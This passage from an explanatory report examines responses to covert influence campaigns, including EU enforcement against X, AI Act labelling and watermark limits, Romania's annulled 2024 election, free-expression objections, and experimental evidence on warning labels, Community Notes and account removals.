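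The Commission issued its first fine under the Act in December 2025, €120 million against X. It found that X sold blue ticks without properly checking who the buyers were, kept an inadequate archive of advertisements and obstructed researchers' access to data. The fine did not concern false content. The findings on advertisements and data access matter most for influence campaigns, because outsiders need this information to check a platform's claims. The Commission had also opened cases against Meta in April 2024, partly over deceptive advertising, and against TikTok in December 2024 over Romania's election.

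The EU's AI Act adds labelling duties, which were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. People and organisations must disclose deepfakes they publish. They must also disclose AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. AI providers must mark their systems' output so that software can recognise it. One method for text uses a secret key to split the vocabulary into two halves before each word and makes the model favour one half. Ordinary text uses the favoured half about 50 percent of the time, and marked text perhaps 70 percent. An ordinary 200-word text would reach 70 percent by chance less than once in ten million times, but a 30-word post would do so about once in 50. A platform that relied on the mark to judge short posts would therefore wrongly accuse huge numbers of people. Paraphrasing also weakens the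 mark, and the user of a downloaded model can leave it out.

Sanctions have not stopped the best-known offenders. The EU sanctioned the Social Design Agency and ANO Dialog, two Russian organisations behind Doppelganger, in July 2023, but Meta was still removing their networks in 2026. Sanctions may nevertheless make it harder for the two organisations to pay European contractors.

The United States has closed most of the offices that worked against foreign influence campaigns. The State Department's Global Engagement Center, which tracked foreign propaganda, lost its legal authority in December 2024, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed its successor in April 2025. Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force in February 2025. Stanford had already wound down its Internet Observatory, a decision DiResta attributes to political pressure. In 2026 a State Department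 contractor advertised for researchers to analyse foreign propaganda and map bot networks, so the government may be rebuilding some of this capacity.

A 2021 law on foreign interference lets Singapore's home affairs minister order platforms to block accounts. The minister first used this power in July 2024, against 95 accounts linked to the exiled Chinese businessman Guo Wengui. The accounts had claimed that China was behind the choice of Singapore's new leader. Appeals go to a special tribunal, and the law limits what the courts can review. A separate law from 2024 prohibits realistic deepfakes of candidates during elections.

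### Romania's annulled election

On 24 November 2024, Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate who had trailed far behind in polls, won the first round of Romania's presidential election with 23 percent of the vote. He had declared no campaign spending. On 4 December the president released intelligence documents describing about 25,000 TikTok accounts that had become very active two weeks before the vote, and $381,000 in payments to influencers. Two days later the Constitutional Court annulled the election, after Romanians abroad had begun voting in the second round.

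Later evidence only partly confirmed this account. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, described coordinated comments and influencers who were paid to publish videos that helped Georgescu. Some of the influencers did not know they were helping him. TikTok reported removing more than 27,000 accounts that a seller of fake engagement had used to promote Georgescu and a far-right party. But the Romanian outlet Snoop reported that the rival National Liberal Party had paid for one of the influencer campaigns. The party said that someone had diverted the campaign to benefit Georgescu. In February 2026, Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee published a submission to the Commission in which TikTok said it had found no evidence of a network of 25,000 accounts associated with Georgescu's campaign.

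In September 2025 prosecutors charged Georgescu over an alleged plot to cause unrest after the annulment, which is a separate matter from how the votes were won. The public evidence therefore supports hidden payments and artificial promotion. It is much weaker on whether Russia directed the decisive part, and nobody has measured how many votes the campaign changed. Georgescu received about 2.12 million votes, and the third-placed candidate, who just missed the second round, received 1.77 million:

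2.12 million − 1.77 million = 0.35 million
0.35 ÷ 2.12 ≈ 0.17

To put Georgescu in the second round, the campaign would have had to win him about one in six of his votes if those voters would otherwise have stayed at home. It would have needed half as many if they would all otherwise have chosen the third-placed candidate. An effect of that size would be extraordinary compared with most exposed influence campaigns. But fewer than 3,000 votes separated second place from third, so even a small effect could have changed who faced Georgescu.

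The Venice Commission, a Council of Europe body that advises on constitutional law, said in January 2025 that courts should not annul an election based only on classified intelligence and should state exactly which violations occurred. The Romanian court's short ruling met that standard poorly. The authorities barred Georgescu from the May rerun, which the centrist Nicușor Dan won with about 54 percent of the vote. Before the rerun, Meta removed a network that originated in Romania and targeted the country across several platforms (Meta's *Q1 2025 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025)).

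### The free-expression objection

Critics see Romania as proof that a government can use the fight against foreign influence to overrule its voters. American conservatives similarly argue that officials and researchers who report posts to platforms are censoring by proxy. In December 2025 the Trump administration barred five Europeans from the United States on similar grounds, including Thierry Breton, the former EU commissioner who had championed the DSA.

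DiResta answers with figures from the Election Integrity Partnership, a project that passed reports about the 2020 American election to platforms. The Global Engagement Center sent it 15 relevant tips, 13 of which mentioned foreign state media. The researchers forwarded nine, the platforms ignored some of what the project sent, and no tip asked for censorship. DiResta helped run the project, so she is defending her own work, but the documents are public. They do not settle whether other officials pressured platforms. In 2024 the US Supreme Court dismissed a case about this because the plaintiffs lacked standing, without deciding whether such pressure was unlawful.

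The objection is strongest against secret evidence and against orders to remove particular opinions, which a minister can issue in Singapore. It is weaker against removing fake accounts, because an American who opposes data centres can say so just as freely after X deletes the account of a Chinese operator posing as a neighbour. But exposing a campaign can also harm debate. Axios ran the headline *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026), although on Linvill's evidence the Chinese accounts had barely touched the movement. Platforms could prevent much of this harm by publishing each network's reach as well as its size, and by letting independent researchers examine the data. Schroeder and colleagues also want audits of any mandatory detection system, because a government could use one to punish platforms selectively.

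### Evidence on labels, warnings and removals

Warnings about specific false claims have the best experimental support. *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (Martel and Rand, 2024) pooled data from 21 experiments involving 14,133 Americans. Warnings reduced belief in false headlines by about 28 percent and willingness to share them by 25 percent. Even among the people who trusted fact-checkers least, the reductions were 13 and 17 percent.

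Labels that only identify content as AI-made have less effect than labels that call it false. In experiments by Altay and Gilardi (2024) with almost 5,000 people in the United States and Britain, the label "AI-generated" lowered the perceived accuracy of headlines by about three percentage points, compared with nine for the label "false". The "AI-generated" label also made people doubt true headlines. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about policy, which moved opinions by almost ten points on average. Telling readers that an AI had written the arguments did not significantly change their effect. The AI Act's labels may therefore help people recognise AI-made content, but they are unlikely to make propaganda much less persuasive.

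Community Notes work well once they appear, but they appear late. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) found that a note cut later reposts by about 46 percent, but reposts over the whole life of a post by only about 12 percent. Those two figures imply how much of the spread was still to come when the note arrived:

0.12 ÷ 0.46 ≈ 0.26

About three quarters of the reposts had already happened. Notes also work only on claims that users can check, and a network that posts opinions under false names may never make such a claim.

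Evidence on removal is more limited. *Censorship in Democracy* (Caesmann, Goldzycher and colleagues, 2024) studied the EU's 2022 ban on the Russian outlets RT and Sputnik, using about 776,000 tweets. Posts by people who had interacted with the outlets became less pro-Russian, but the effect disappeared within two weeks, perhaps because other suppliers of propaganda became more active. RT and Sputnik had large, open audiences, so the result may not apply to covert networks.

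Removing a covert network before it has followers prevents its posts from reaching people, and the Chinese user's own reports suggest that platforms can do this within days. No one has measured how much these removals affect people's opinions, but the effect is probably very small for campaigns that almost nobody sees. Stopping the few networks that are about to reach a newspaper, a radio station or a popular influencer would bring a larger benefit, but a count of deleted accounts does not measure that benefit.
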